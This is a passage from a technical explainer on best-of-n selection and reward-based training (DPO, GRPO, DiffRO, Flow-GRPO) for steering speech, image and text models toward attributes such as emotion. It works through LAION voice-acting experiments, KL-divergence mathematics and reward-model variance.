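The takes V3 selected had the highest naturalness ratings, but the speech recogniser got 25% of their words wrong, compared with 5% for V4. To see why, suppose take A has a word error rate of 25% and a naturalness of 6, while take B has 5% and 4. V3 selects A by 4.5 to 3.8, V4 selects B by 15.4 to 15.0, and V5 ties them at 13.5.

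V3 is lenient in practice, even though multiplying gives a take with no intelligible words a score of zero. Doubling a low naturalness rating from 2 to 4 makes up for losing half the words. Under V4, a gain of one naturalness point never offsets more than about 8 extra percentage points of word errors.

LAION recommends V4 for general use and calls its word error rate the cleanest, but V2 and V6 had lower rates. The better argument for V4 is that it sounds more natural than either of them, with modestly more errors. Each figure is an average over only 24 winners, so chance could affect it considerably. V5 differs from V4 only in weighting intelligibility at 10 instead of 12, yet its error rate is more than three times as high. A few badly garbled winners could produce that gap. V6's low error rate fits this explanation, since its threshold removes such takes.

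V3's lead in naturalness is also probably smaller than it looks. The same scorer chose and graded the winners, so takes it overrated were more likely to win. A separate detector found a laugh, sigh or other burst in only 54% of V3's winners, compared with 62% of V4's, even though the scorer had been trained to rate clips without a burst at zero. Either the detector missed bursts in V3's winners, or the scorer gave good ratings to takes that had none.

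### Adherence to the direction

A take can score well on quality without following its direction. LAION found a correlation of about −0.04 between a quality reward, made up of intelligibility, burst naturalness and genuineness, and a measure of how well the audio matched the written direction. If that figure is right, the best of 100 takes by quality will, on average, follow a direction such as "bitter" no better than a take chosen at random. LAION concludes that the reward has to include adherence to the direction if adherence matters, and uses a second formula that adds it. A third formula adds the target emotion instead, with a weight of about 1.5.

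The near-zero correlation may partly reflect a poor measure of adherence. LAION measures adherence by comparing numerical representations of the audio and the text, and in another of its experiments these similarities were too noisy to rank takes. In a pilot, the same technique tracked broad qualities such as energy moderately well (a correlation of 0.57) but was close to chance on fine details of style. Random errors push any correlation toward zero, so quality and adherence might be more closely related than the measured correlation of −0.04. Adding a noisy measure to the reward would also do little for adherence. When the direction names an emotion, an emotion rater is probably the better choice.

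### When two rewards conflict

Some pairs of rewards conflict, so a model can't score high on both. Chen and colleagues wanted their model to follow the instructed emotion while keeping the voice from the reference recording. They trained it on contradictory requests, such as a happy instruction with a sad recording, and needed separate rewards for emotion and speaker identity.

The first candidate for the speaker reward was a similarity score between 0 and 1. The network that computes it is meant to detect who is speaking, but pitch and emotion also affect the score, because people sound different when they are happy or angry. The takes that scored highest on the emotion classifier therefore tended to score lower on similarity. After four passes through the training data with both rewards, the model's results were largely unchanged or worse.

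To avoid rewarding takes for copying the reference recording's mood, Chen and colleagues replaced the similarity score with a pass/fail check. A speaker-verification model tests whether two recordings come from the same person, and every take that passes gets the same speaker reward. Training compares takes in groups of eight. If all eight pass, only the emotion reward distinguishes them. If only one fails, it is heavily penalized, with a speaker reward about 2.6 standard deviations below the group's average.

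Over the full training programme, which included this reward, preference training and the Kimi-Audio stage, the share of English clips with the instructed emotion rose from 58.8% to 89.4% with neutral reference recordings, and from 48.8% to 78.2% with references in a conflicting emotion. However, the share of clips that passed speaker verification fell from 99.2% to 91.0% with neutral references and from 99.4% to 95.8% with conflicting ones. Chen and colleagues regard this as an expected result of changing a voice's pitch and energy, and say the speaker's basic identity survives. But with neutral references, about one English clip in eleven failed the same kind of check that training had rewarded the model for passing, so a product that depends on a recognisable voice would still need to discard those clips.

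## Choosing the best of n samples

Best-of-n draws n samples from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, choosing at random if several tie. The base model could have produced any of these outputs itself, so selection only changes how likely each one is. When no two outputs have the same reward, simple formulas describe that change.

### The mathematics of selection

Suppose the program picks the best of n samples and then draws one fresh sample from the base model. All n + 1 draws come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest reward. The fresh sample has it with probability 1/(n + 1), so the best of the n samples beats it with probability n/(n + 1).

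The KL divergence takes a few more steps. Give each output a rank u, the share of the base model's outputs that score below it. For a single random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all n samples rank below u, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single sample. Selection multiplies the probability of an output with rank u by that factor. With n = 10, an output at the very top becomes ten times as likely, and a middling one about fifty times less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners. Since log u averages −1/n among winners,

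KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gain in reward depends on how the rewards are distributed. The last column of the table assumes a normal distribution.

| n | Chance that the winner beats a fresh sample | KL divergence (nats) | Expected reward of the winner (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
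| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

The first nine extra samples add 1.54 standard deviations, the next 90 add 0.97, and the next 900 add 0.73. The KL divergence also grows slowly with n. Ziegler and colleagues let reinforcement learning move their model about 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Best-of-n would need about 1,100 samples to move 6 nats and about 60,000 to move 10.

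The KL formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although researchers had long quoted it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Even if selection always returns that output, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 for n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula also overestimates the divergence for short factual answers. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already well above the true value at about 20 samples. It is accurate when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, which is normally true of recordings and images. The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound when outputs can tie.

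Both formulas hold for any reward, including a useless one. If the reward were an arbitrary number computed from the audio file, the best of ten takes would still beat a fresh take 90.9% of the time by that number, and the distribution would still move 1.40 nats. The benefit depends on how well the reward tracks the desired quality. If reward and quality are jointly normal, the expected gain in quality is the gain in reward multiplied by their correlation, with both gains measured in standard deviations. LAION's scorer for the naturalness of vocal bursts has a correlation of 0.50 with the ratings it predicts, so the best of 100 takes would be about 1.25 standard deviations above average in those ratings, compared with 2.51 in the scorer's own scores. Taking the best of 1,000 would add another 0.37 to the gain in ratings. Real rewards can do worse than this, because true quality sometimes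 falls when n is large.

### Ten takes of a frightened line

LAION's *Voice-Acting Best-of-10* applies best-of-n selection to speech. LAION took 20 recordings of people speaking, half in German and half in English, each labelled with an emotion or a similar state. For each recording, it wrote a new three-sentence script and an acting direction, then had its 8-billion-parameter speech model perform the script ten times in the recorded voice.

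One German script is about a scratching noise behind a wall. The direction calls for a man who starts out composed, then becomes shaky and rushed, as if something were coming closer. LAION scored every take for burst naturalness (0 to 10), genuineness (0 to 6) and intelligibility. To calculate its default reward, it rescaled naturalness and genuineness from 0 to 1 across the whole study, added them, and multiplied the sum by intelligibility.

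| Take | Naturalness | Genuineness | Intelligibility | Default reward | Intelligibility × naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.32 | 0.97 | **1.447** | 4.87 |
| 5 | 6.31 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.290 | **6.31** |
| 3 | 5.07 | 1.74 | 0.97 | 1.204 | 4.95 |
| 7 | 4.92 | 1.59 | 1.00 | 1.151 | 4.92 |
| 8 | 4.27 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 0.994 | 4.05 |
| 6 | 3.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.866 | 3.40 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.53 | 0.97 | 0.682 | 1.62 |
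| 1 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.566 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.237 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.058 | 0.00 |

Under the default reward, take 0 wins because of its genuineness. Without genuineness, take 5 wins and take 0 drops to fourth. Intelligibility alone doesn't determine a winner, since four takes have a perfect score. The rewards with and without genuineness produce different winners in 9 of the study's 20 groups.

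The scores can't show which of the two takes is better. The takes differ by 1.31 points in naturalness, and LAION found that its burst scorer's predicted ratings are off by 2.3 points on average. More importantly, neither reward measures fear, so any fear in the chosen take comes from the direction and the script.

In other groups, the result can depend heavily on a single take. In the group for joy, one take scored 5.09 for naturalness and the other nine scored below 1.6, so a smaller pool could easily have missed it. In the group for teasing, the most natural take scored 6.06, but the speech recogniser got 62% of its words wrong. The default reward instead ranked a clear take highest, though it scored only 1.48 for naturalness.

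### The comparison with real recordings

LAION also compared the best of ten takes with the human recording whose voice the model had copied. In all 20 groups, the highest naturalness score among the takes was above the recording's, by 3.07 points on average, and so was the highest genuineness score, by 0.91 points on average. The two highest scores often came from different takes. The take with the highest default reward beat the recording on genuineness in 95% of groups and on naturalness in 85%.

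These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the best of ten takes would beat a recording 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time, even if the recording were just another draw from the model. The averages are more informative because they involve no selection. The average take scored 3.34 for naturalness and 1.48 for genuineness, compared with 2.89 and 1.09 for the recordings. The model's ordinary output therefore scored higher than real human speech, which casts some doubt on the scorers.

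The comparison was also uneven. The model performed dramatic new scripts, while the caption for the fear recording describes a man speaking in a neutral tone. A neutral recording without sobs or gasps will score low for burst naturalness. LAION also used the same rewards to choose the takes and to score them, and it reports no listening test. The study shows that selection raises these scores, but it can't show that the chosen takes sound better than the recordings.

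### How the reward grows with n

LAION measured the effect of n for the 4.55-billion-parameter model using the same 24 pools of 100 takes it used to compare reward formulas. The reward was intelligibility multiplied by a measure of how closely the audio matched written descriptions.

| n | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the winner | 1.727 | 1.885 | 2.024 | 2.094 | 2.134 |

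LAION calls 25 to 50 takes the sweet spot, since going from 5 takes to 25 gives 73% of the increase in reward that going from 5 to 100 would, and going to 50 gives 90%. If rewards were normally distributed, these figures would be 60% and 81%. The gains probably level off faster here because the intelligibility score can't exceed 1 and many takes already score close to that.

Two runs with the 8-billion-parameter model went up to 1,000 takes, using the default reward from the best-of-10 study. In LAION's *MOSS-8B LGT best-of-N*, the winning take's average reward rose 17.5%, from 0.788 with 100 takes to 0.926 with 1,000. The gain was 0.049 from 50 to 100 takes and 0.010 from 900 to 1,000. LAION concludes that the reward does not plateau, although it puts the bend in the curve at 300 to 500 takes.

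LAION's *MOSS-8B Voice-Acting* reaches the opposite conclusion from similar data and places a plateau at about 600 takes. Across 13 groups of 1,000 takes, the best take's advantage over the average was 0.514 at n = 100, 0.651 at 500 and 0.691 at 1,000. The 34% increase between 100 and 1,000 takes is slightly more than the 29% that a normal distribution predicts. Both curves keep rising ever more slowly, so where the plateau falls depends on how small a gain one ignores.

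Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. For one voice in the second run, the advantage rose only from 0.666 to 0.674 after 400 takes. For another, it rose from 0.554 at 100 takes to 0.954 at 1,000. For some prompts, even the best of many takes can score low. In a separate run with the smaller model, the best of 1,000 takes scored 0.90 for a scene of primal fear but only about 0.61 for a shouting orc, because the model garbled the shouted words.

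### Choosing n against the cost

Best-of-n's running time grows more slowly than n when a processor generates many takes at once. In the 13-group study, LAION measured 11.4 seconds for one take generated alone and 54 seconds for 100 takes generated together. Scoring adds 0.37 seconds per take, mostly for speech recognition. Best-of-100 therefore takes about a minute and a half, and best-of-1,000 about 15 minutes. Generating takes together saves less on a busy service, which could have used the same capacity for other users' requests.

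At these speeds, increasing the number of takes from 500 to 1,000 raises the reward by 0.039 and requires nearly eight more minutes, enough to run best-of-100 on five other lines.

A single pool is enough to estimate the results for every smaller n. The ten frightened takes contain 252 different groups of five. Take 0 wins in half of these groups and take 5 wins in 28%. The winners' default reward averages 1.34, compared with 0.85 for a random take and 1.45 for the best of all ten, so five takes would capture about 82% of the gain from ten. If listeners rated the ten takes, the same calculation would show how the winner's rating changes with n, which would be a better basis for choosing n than the reward that selects the takes.

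*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to cases where a developer knows the true outcome of only one response per prompt. For each candidate n, the method estimates the improvement over a single sample and a lower limit that allows for uncertainty. The safer of its selection rules picks the n with the highest lower limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero. In tests on school mathematics with up to 256 samples, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the n with the highest estimate. But the estimates become imprecise at large n, because the data contain few of the responses that would be selected from so many samples.

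The number of samples can also vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose rewards are normally distributed and the best sample so far is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. One more sample will then raise the maximum by 0.029 standard deviations on average, compared with only 0.002 if the best is already at 2.5. The method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) weighs this expected gain against the compute needed for another sample. It uses the upper half of the rewards seen so far to estimate the chance of a higher one. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar method that stops early when the samples have similar rewards and continues when the rewards vary widely.

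A simpler rule is to keep sampling until an output passes a fixed reward threshold. If one output in ten passes, this takes ten draws on average. According to formulas from Beirami and colleagues, the accepted output beats a fresh sample 95% of the time, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10, but the distribution moves 2.30 nats instead of 1.40. Best-of-26 moves it equally far and wins 96.3% of the time. For the same change in the distribution, best-of-n therefore wins slightly more often but needs more draws. The threshold rule also requires a reward whose absolute value is meaningful, and a limit on the number of draws in case no output passes.

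### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-n always returns the top scorer, even when its lead is too small to mean anything. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing the winner at random, with better chances for higher rewards:

P(choose sample i) = e^(rᵢ/λ) / (e^(r₁/λ) + … + e^(rₙ/λ))

λ is a temperature applied to finished outputs instead of tokens. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as λ grows large, it chooses at random. With the default rewards of the ten frightened takes and λ = 0.2, take 0 has a 46% chance of being chosen, take 5 has 21%, take 3 has 14% and take 7 has 10%. The most garbled and most lifeless takes in a pool would rarely be chosen, but a listener who requested the line several times would hear some variety.

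 In this pool, takes 2 and 9 together would win less than once in 500 draws.

As n grows, the results approach a distribution in which each output's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/λ) and rescaled. No other distribution gives a higher average reward for the same KL divergence from the original, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target. For rewards between 0 and 1, the distance from that target is at most sinh²(1/2λ)/n nats. With 100 samples, this bound is 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5 but 55 nats at λ = 0.1, which is too large to be useful, so the result mainly covers mild steering. The paper proves these properties and leaves tests on real generative models to future work.

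### Long outputs and selection in blocks

Best-of-n becomes much less efficient when the reward is an average over many parts of a long output. Suppose each sentence of a story has a 50% chance of sounding sad, independently of the others, and the goal is a story in which at least 70% do. Short stories reach 70% by luck fairly often, but long ones rarely do, because their share of sad sentences is usually close to 50%.

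| Sentences in the story | Chance that one story is at least 70% sad | Stories needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 16 |
| 50 | 0.33% | about 900 |
| 100 | 0.004% | about 76,000 |

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that if the parts of a sample are independent and the total reward is the average of the parts' rewards, the n needed for a fixed gain grows exponentially with the number of parts.

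Selecting one sentence at a time avoids this growth. If the program draws two versions of each sentence and keeps the sadder one, the chance that at least one is sad is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. About 75% of the finished story's sentences will therefore be sad, whatever its length. A story of 100 sentences requires 200 sentence drafts, while selection among whole stories would require about 7.6 million. But the program has to stop and calculate the reward after every sentence, which takes a lot of computation if the reward model is large.

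Real sentences aren't independent. A story that opens sadly tends to stay sad, so whole stories differ more than this calculation assumes, and ordinary best-of-n works better than it predicts. Experiments with language models still favour smaller blocks. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) reports that selecting block by block reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer samples. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), choosing among 4 candidates for every 16 tokens gave a higher reward than choosing among 16 whole responses of up to 256 tokens, with a quarter of the generated text. The reward was the lowest score among several objectives, so the gain did not come from raising one objective at the expense of another.

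Block selection can also move the model much further from the base model. Beirami and colleagues show that the upper limit on KL divergence is the usual best-of-n formula multiplied by the number of blocks. For 16 blocks with 4 candidates each, the limit is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16 whole responses. The actual divergence may be lower, but block selection, though more efficient, gives a weaker guarantee that the output stays close to the base model's.

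The method also needs a reward that can score an unfinished output. *Controlled Decoding* uses a model that scores the text so far, which lets the program drop unpromising continuations early. A reward that only measures the current block could spoil an attribute that develops over time. For example, the frightened man in LAION's script should start out composed, and choosing the most frightened version of every sentence would remove the build-up of fear.

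### Searching over starting noise for images

Best-of-n can also be applied to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. With a common type of sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, so choosing among images for a given prompt means choosing among starting noises. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested this on the image generator FLUX.1-dev with 200 varied prompts and a search budget enough for 96 candidate images per prompt.

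They compared four ways of choosing the winner. An aesthetic predictor estimates, from the picture alone, how people would rate its visual quality. CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward predicts people's overall preferences. The fourth method ranks the candidates by each of these scores and averages the ranks. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then graded the winners from 0 to 100 on qualities such as accuracy, originality and emotional resonance.

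| Score used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting with each scorer raised that scorer's own measure the most. Selecting for aesthetics slightly reduced the match with the prompt, and selecting for the match slightly reduced the aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues explain that the aesthetic predictor often gives higher scores to highly stylised images that stray from the prompt. Images selected by average rank scored highest when Gemini judged them. Gemini had played no part in the selection, so this evidence is stronger than LAION's comparison, although the judge was still a model.

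The best scorer depended on the task. On a second benchmark, which checks whether images show the requested colours, shapes, textures and arrangements, ImageReward did best in all six categories and raised the texture score from 0.63 to 0.74. The aesthetic predictor lowered scores in five of the six, including texture, which fell to 0.58. Neither benchmark tested a specific style, so someone who wants a woodcut would need a scorer that recognises woodcuts.

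Ma and colleagues also tried searching among noises close to the best one found so far, or branching partway through the denoising. With the average-rank scorer, Gemini gave the images from these methods grades of 87.25 and 86.84, slightly below the 88.18 for simple random search. With selection, the smaller model PixArt-Σ received a grade of 85.62, compared with 84.29 for one unselected image from the larger FLUX, and used about 9% of the computation.

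Judging candidates before they are finished could reduce computation further. *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) describes an earlier image editor, ICEdit, that makes a quick preview from each starting noise, has a multimodal language model pick the best preview, and runs the full process only from the noise that produced it. Previews made with very few steps are often still noisy, which makes the choice less reliable, but using more steps saves less computation.

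## Training the model toward the attribute

Developers can train the model until a single sample is likely to have the attribute, instead of selecting among samples at every request. The methods below learn from different kinds of data, but all aim, roughly, to raise the average reward without moving the model far from the base model.

### The target distribution

For a given prompt x, let p₀ be the base model's distribution over outputs and p the trained model's. Training looks for the p that maximises

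(average reward under p) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β is the price, in reward, of each nat of KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the trained model's outputs, so the whole expression equals −β times the average of log(p / (p₀ × e^(r/β))). Apart from a constant, that average is the KL divergence between p and a reweighted base distribution, in which each output's probability grows by a factor of e^(r/β). This divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best p is

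p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Soft best-of-n has the same target, with its temperature λ in place of β, as Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) show in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

Suppose a speech model reads a line flatly 70% of the time, with mild sadness 25% and tearfully 5%. A sadness reward gives these deliveries 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, their weights are 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.68 and 0.05 × e² = 0.37. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.75 gives the new probabilities.

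| Delivery | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 70% | 40% | 13% | 0.4% |
| Mildly sad | 1 | 25% | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Tearful | 2 | 5% | 21% | 52% | 91% |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 1.91 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 2.54 |

A high β leaves many flat readings, while a low β makes nearly every take tearful, including takes of lines that call for restraint. A delivery that the base model never produces would stay at zero probability whatever its reward. Training only approximates this target, partly because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change learned on one prompt also affects others.

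### Supervised fine-tuning on selected samples

The simplest method turns selection into training data. The developer draws n samples for each of many prompts, keeps the best sample for each, and trains the model to reproduce the winners. For a winner y, the loss is

−log p(y | x)

The probability of an output is a product over its tokens, so this loss is a sum over tokens. The program feeds the model the prompt and the winner's tokens so far, then adjusts the weights to make the winner's next token more likely. If the model learns this perfectly, one sample from it is as good as the winner of a best-of-n draw from the base model. The developer can then draw a new pool from the improved model and repeat.

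Training on only the best samples discards what the model could learn from the others. Jiao and colleagues propose keeping all the samples and multiplying each one's loss by e^(r/β). In the example above, 1,000 takes would include about 700 flat, 250 mildly sad and 50 tearful ones. At β = 1, their weights of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 give the same 40%, 39% and 21% as in the table. At β = 0.25, the 50 tearful takes would carry 91% of the total weight, so the model would learn mostly from them, including their accidental features.

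### DPO

DPO learns from pairs in which one output is better than the other. It relies on a rearrangement of the formula for p*:

r(x, y) = β × log(p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)) + β × log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. The trained model can therefore serve as its own reward model. For a preferred output A and a rejected output B, the loss is

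−log σ(β × log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β × log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Before training, p equals p₀, so the predicted chance of preferring A is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, a common setting, suppose training makes A about 150 times as likely and B about 150 times less likely. The prediction rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. Such factors sound enormous, but for an output of 200 tokens they require each token's probability to change by only about 2.5%.

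The loss depends only on the gap between A and B, so it can fall even when A becomes less likely, as long as B's likelihood falls more. Developers can counter this by adding a small amount of the fine-tuning loss on A.

Speech presents a further difficulty because takes of the same line often sound so alike that it is hard to say which is better (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025, *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*).

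### GRPO

GRPO replaces the fixed pairs with fresh samples and an automatic reward. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of outputs, and the program converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If four takes receive 0, 0, 1 and 2 for sadness, the average is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.83, and the advantages are −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51. Training then makes the tokens of the last two takes more likely and those of the first two less likely. It does this by maximising the average, over all tokens in the group, of

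min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model generated the take. Clipping limits ρ to a narrow range. With ε = 0.2, a good take adds nothing more to the objective once its tokens are 20% more likely, so one lucky group can't change the model much in a single update.

Older reinforcement learning methods such as PPO train a second network, called a value network, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *EmphTTS* (2026), a project on controlling emphasis in speech, also chose GRPO because it doesn't require collecting preference pairs. But *SpeechGym* (2026) points out that when every sample in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the group produces no gradient. If the reward is pass/fail and none of 16 takes sounds sad, the model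 learns nothing about sadness from that prompt.

### Backpropagation through the reward

GRPO uses only the final score of each take. When the reward model is a neural network, a program can also calculate which small changes to the take would raise its score. DiffRO, Gao and colleagues' method for speech, uses this information.

They applied it to CosyVoice 2, which generates speech in stages. A language model produces speech tokens, a second model turns the tokens into a detailed description of the sound, and a third produces the waveform. DiffRO's reward model reads the tokens directly, so training skips the two later stages. For emotion, the reward is

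log P(requested emotion | speech tokens)

Choosing a token would normally block backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each weight affects the reward, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged. DiffRO therefore uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logits and computes a weighted blend of all the tokens, in which one usually dominates. Because this blend changes smoothly with the speech model's weights, backpropagation can run from the reward back through the reward model and into the speech model.

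The reward model's gradient gives far more information per sample than a single score does. But it also pushes the generator toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly, which can produce audible artefacts.

### Accuracy is not enough for training

Best-of-n only picks the top scorer, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this doesn't hold for reinforcement learning. If a reward model scores flat, mildly sad and tearful takes 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead of 0, 1 and 2, the ranking is the same, and best-of-10 still returns a tearful take 40% of the time. But with β = 1, the training target contains only 5.1% tearful takes, up from 5% at the start.

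Training is slow when the reward has low variance across the model's own outputs for a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum time tenfold. In a simplified model of training, they also construct a perfectly accurate reward that takes arbitrarily long to improve the outputs, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that works quickly because it gives a high score to one very good output.

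The experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true scores. One test reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the gaps between scores, giving a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly. Less accurate rewards raised the true score faster than the test reward, which ranked perfectly but had small gaps. Early in training, one also raised it faster than ArmoRM's own scores did.

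After one pass through the data, improvement in the true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, so their exact values mean little. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the gains from an inaccurate reward level off sooner and can reverse.

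GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which should remove part of the problem by enlarging small gaps between them. But it enlarges noise equally, and it can't separate samples that all received the same score. Developers can check the spread of scores before training by scoring several samples per prompt. That spread also depends on the model that generates the samples, and in Razin and colleagues' tests the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another.

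### What training adds to selection

The simplest reason to train is to save compute over many requests. Suppose a training run takes 100 GPU-hours and makes a single take as good as the best of eight. At LAION's speed of 1.1 seconds per take, each request saves 7.7 seconds, so the run saves as much GPU time as it used after about 47,000 requests. Nine audiobooks of 5,000 lines each would fall short of that number, but a busy voice service could reach it in a day. Training also helps when a user can't wait for several samples.

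In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GRPO needs random steps with known probabilities, but the model's usual sampler determines the whole image from the starting noise. They therefore added noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of images the same. They generated training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training more than four times as fast.

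The score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks for requested objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 63% to 95%. A run without the KL penalty also reached 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 with the penalty. Another run without the penalty, which used a model of people's overall preferences as the reward, produced nearly identical images in a single style from different starting noises.

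Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of the GenEval gain could have come from selection. For each of 553 prompts, they generated 32 images with the base model and 32 with the trained model, and counted an image as correct only if it met every requirement exactly.

| Skill | One base sample | At least one correct in 32 base samples | One trained sample | Base samples needed to match one trained sample |
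|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| A colour for each of two objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |
| Relative position | 16% | 69% | 94% | more than 128 |

Across all skills except position, selecting among 8 base samples recovered 90% of the gain from training, but for position it recovered only 41%. The base model never solved 31 of the 100 position prompts in 32 attempts each, while the trained model solved those prompts 93% of the time. The base model could often draw both objects, but it put them in its usual layout instead of the requested one.

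If training only reweighted the samples for each prompt separately, prompts with no successes could hardly have improved this much. Zhang and Liu attribute the improvement to successes on some position prompts, which changed model weights that all such prompts share. Their own smaller training runs fit this explanation. After 26,000 training images of position prompts, training helped about as much as drawing one extra sample. After 78,000, the model's success rate on prompts it previously could not solve was 45% if it had trained on both objects and 14% if it had trained on neither.

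By analogy, a speech model that can whisper some lines but not others might learn to whisper all of them. This is a conjecture, because the study covers only the content of images, not their manner. Zhang and Liu also judged success with the same detector that supplied the training reward. Training made images for the same prompt about a third less varied.

Training produced an adapter, a small set of added weights whose strength a user can adjust. The success rate for position rose from 16% at strength 0 to 33% at 0.25, 59% at 0.5, 86% at 0.75 and 94% at 1. A user who finds the full effect too strong can therefore reduce it without retraining.

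### Giving a text model a persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small language models to adopt personas such as sarcastic, poetic, remorseful or loving. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following those statements, and each small model answered the same prompts without them. They then trained the small models with DPO, treating the larger model's answer as the better one in every pair, so nobody had to judge individual answers.

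The small model next wrote its own training text in the new persona: 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text made the persona more persistent. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. A classifier then predicted the persona from that reply. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained with DPO alone and 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained with both DPO and fine-tuning. The trained models also kept their personas more reliably than prompted ones when users told them to stop role-playing.

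The language model GLM 4.5 Air judged the trained models' answers more coherent than those from prompting in 89% of comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 93% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 57% for Gemma 3 4B. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers for training, so it may have favoured its own style.

Maiya and colleagues report mixed results on general ability after the training. With the loving persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 59.5% to 70.0%. They nonetheless conclude that the training had little or no effect on general ability, except for a deliberately harmful persona.

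### Training speech models to express emotion

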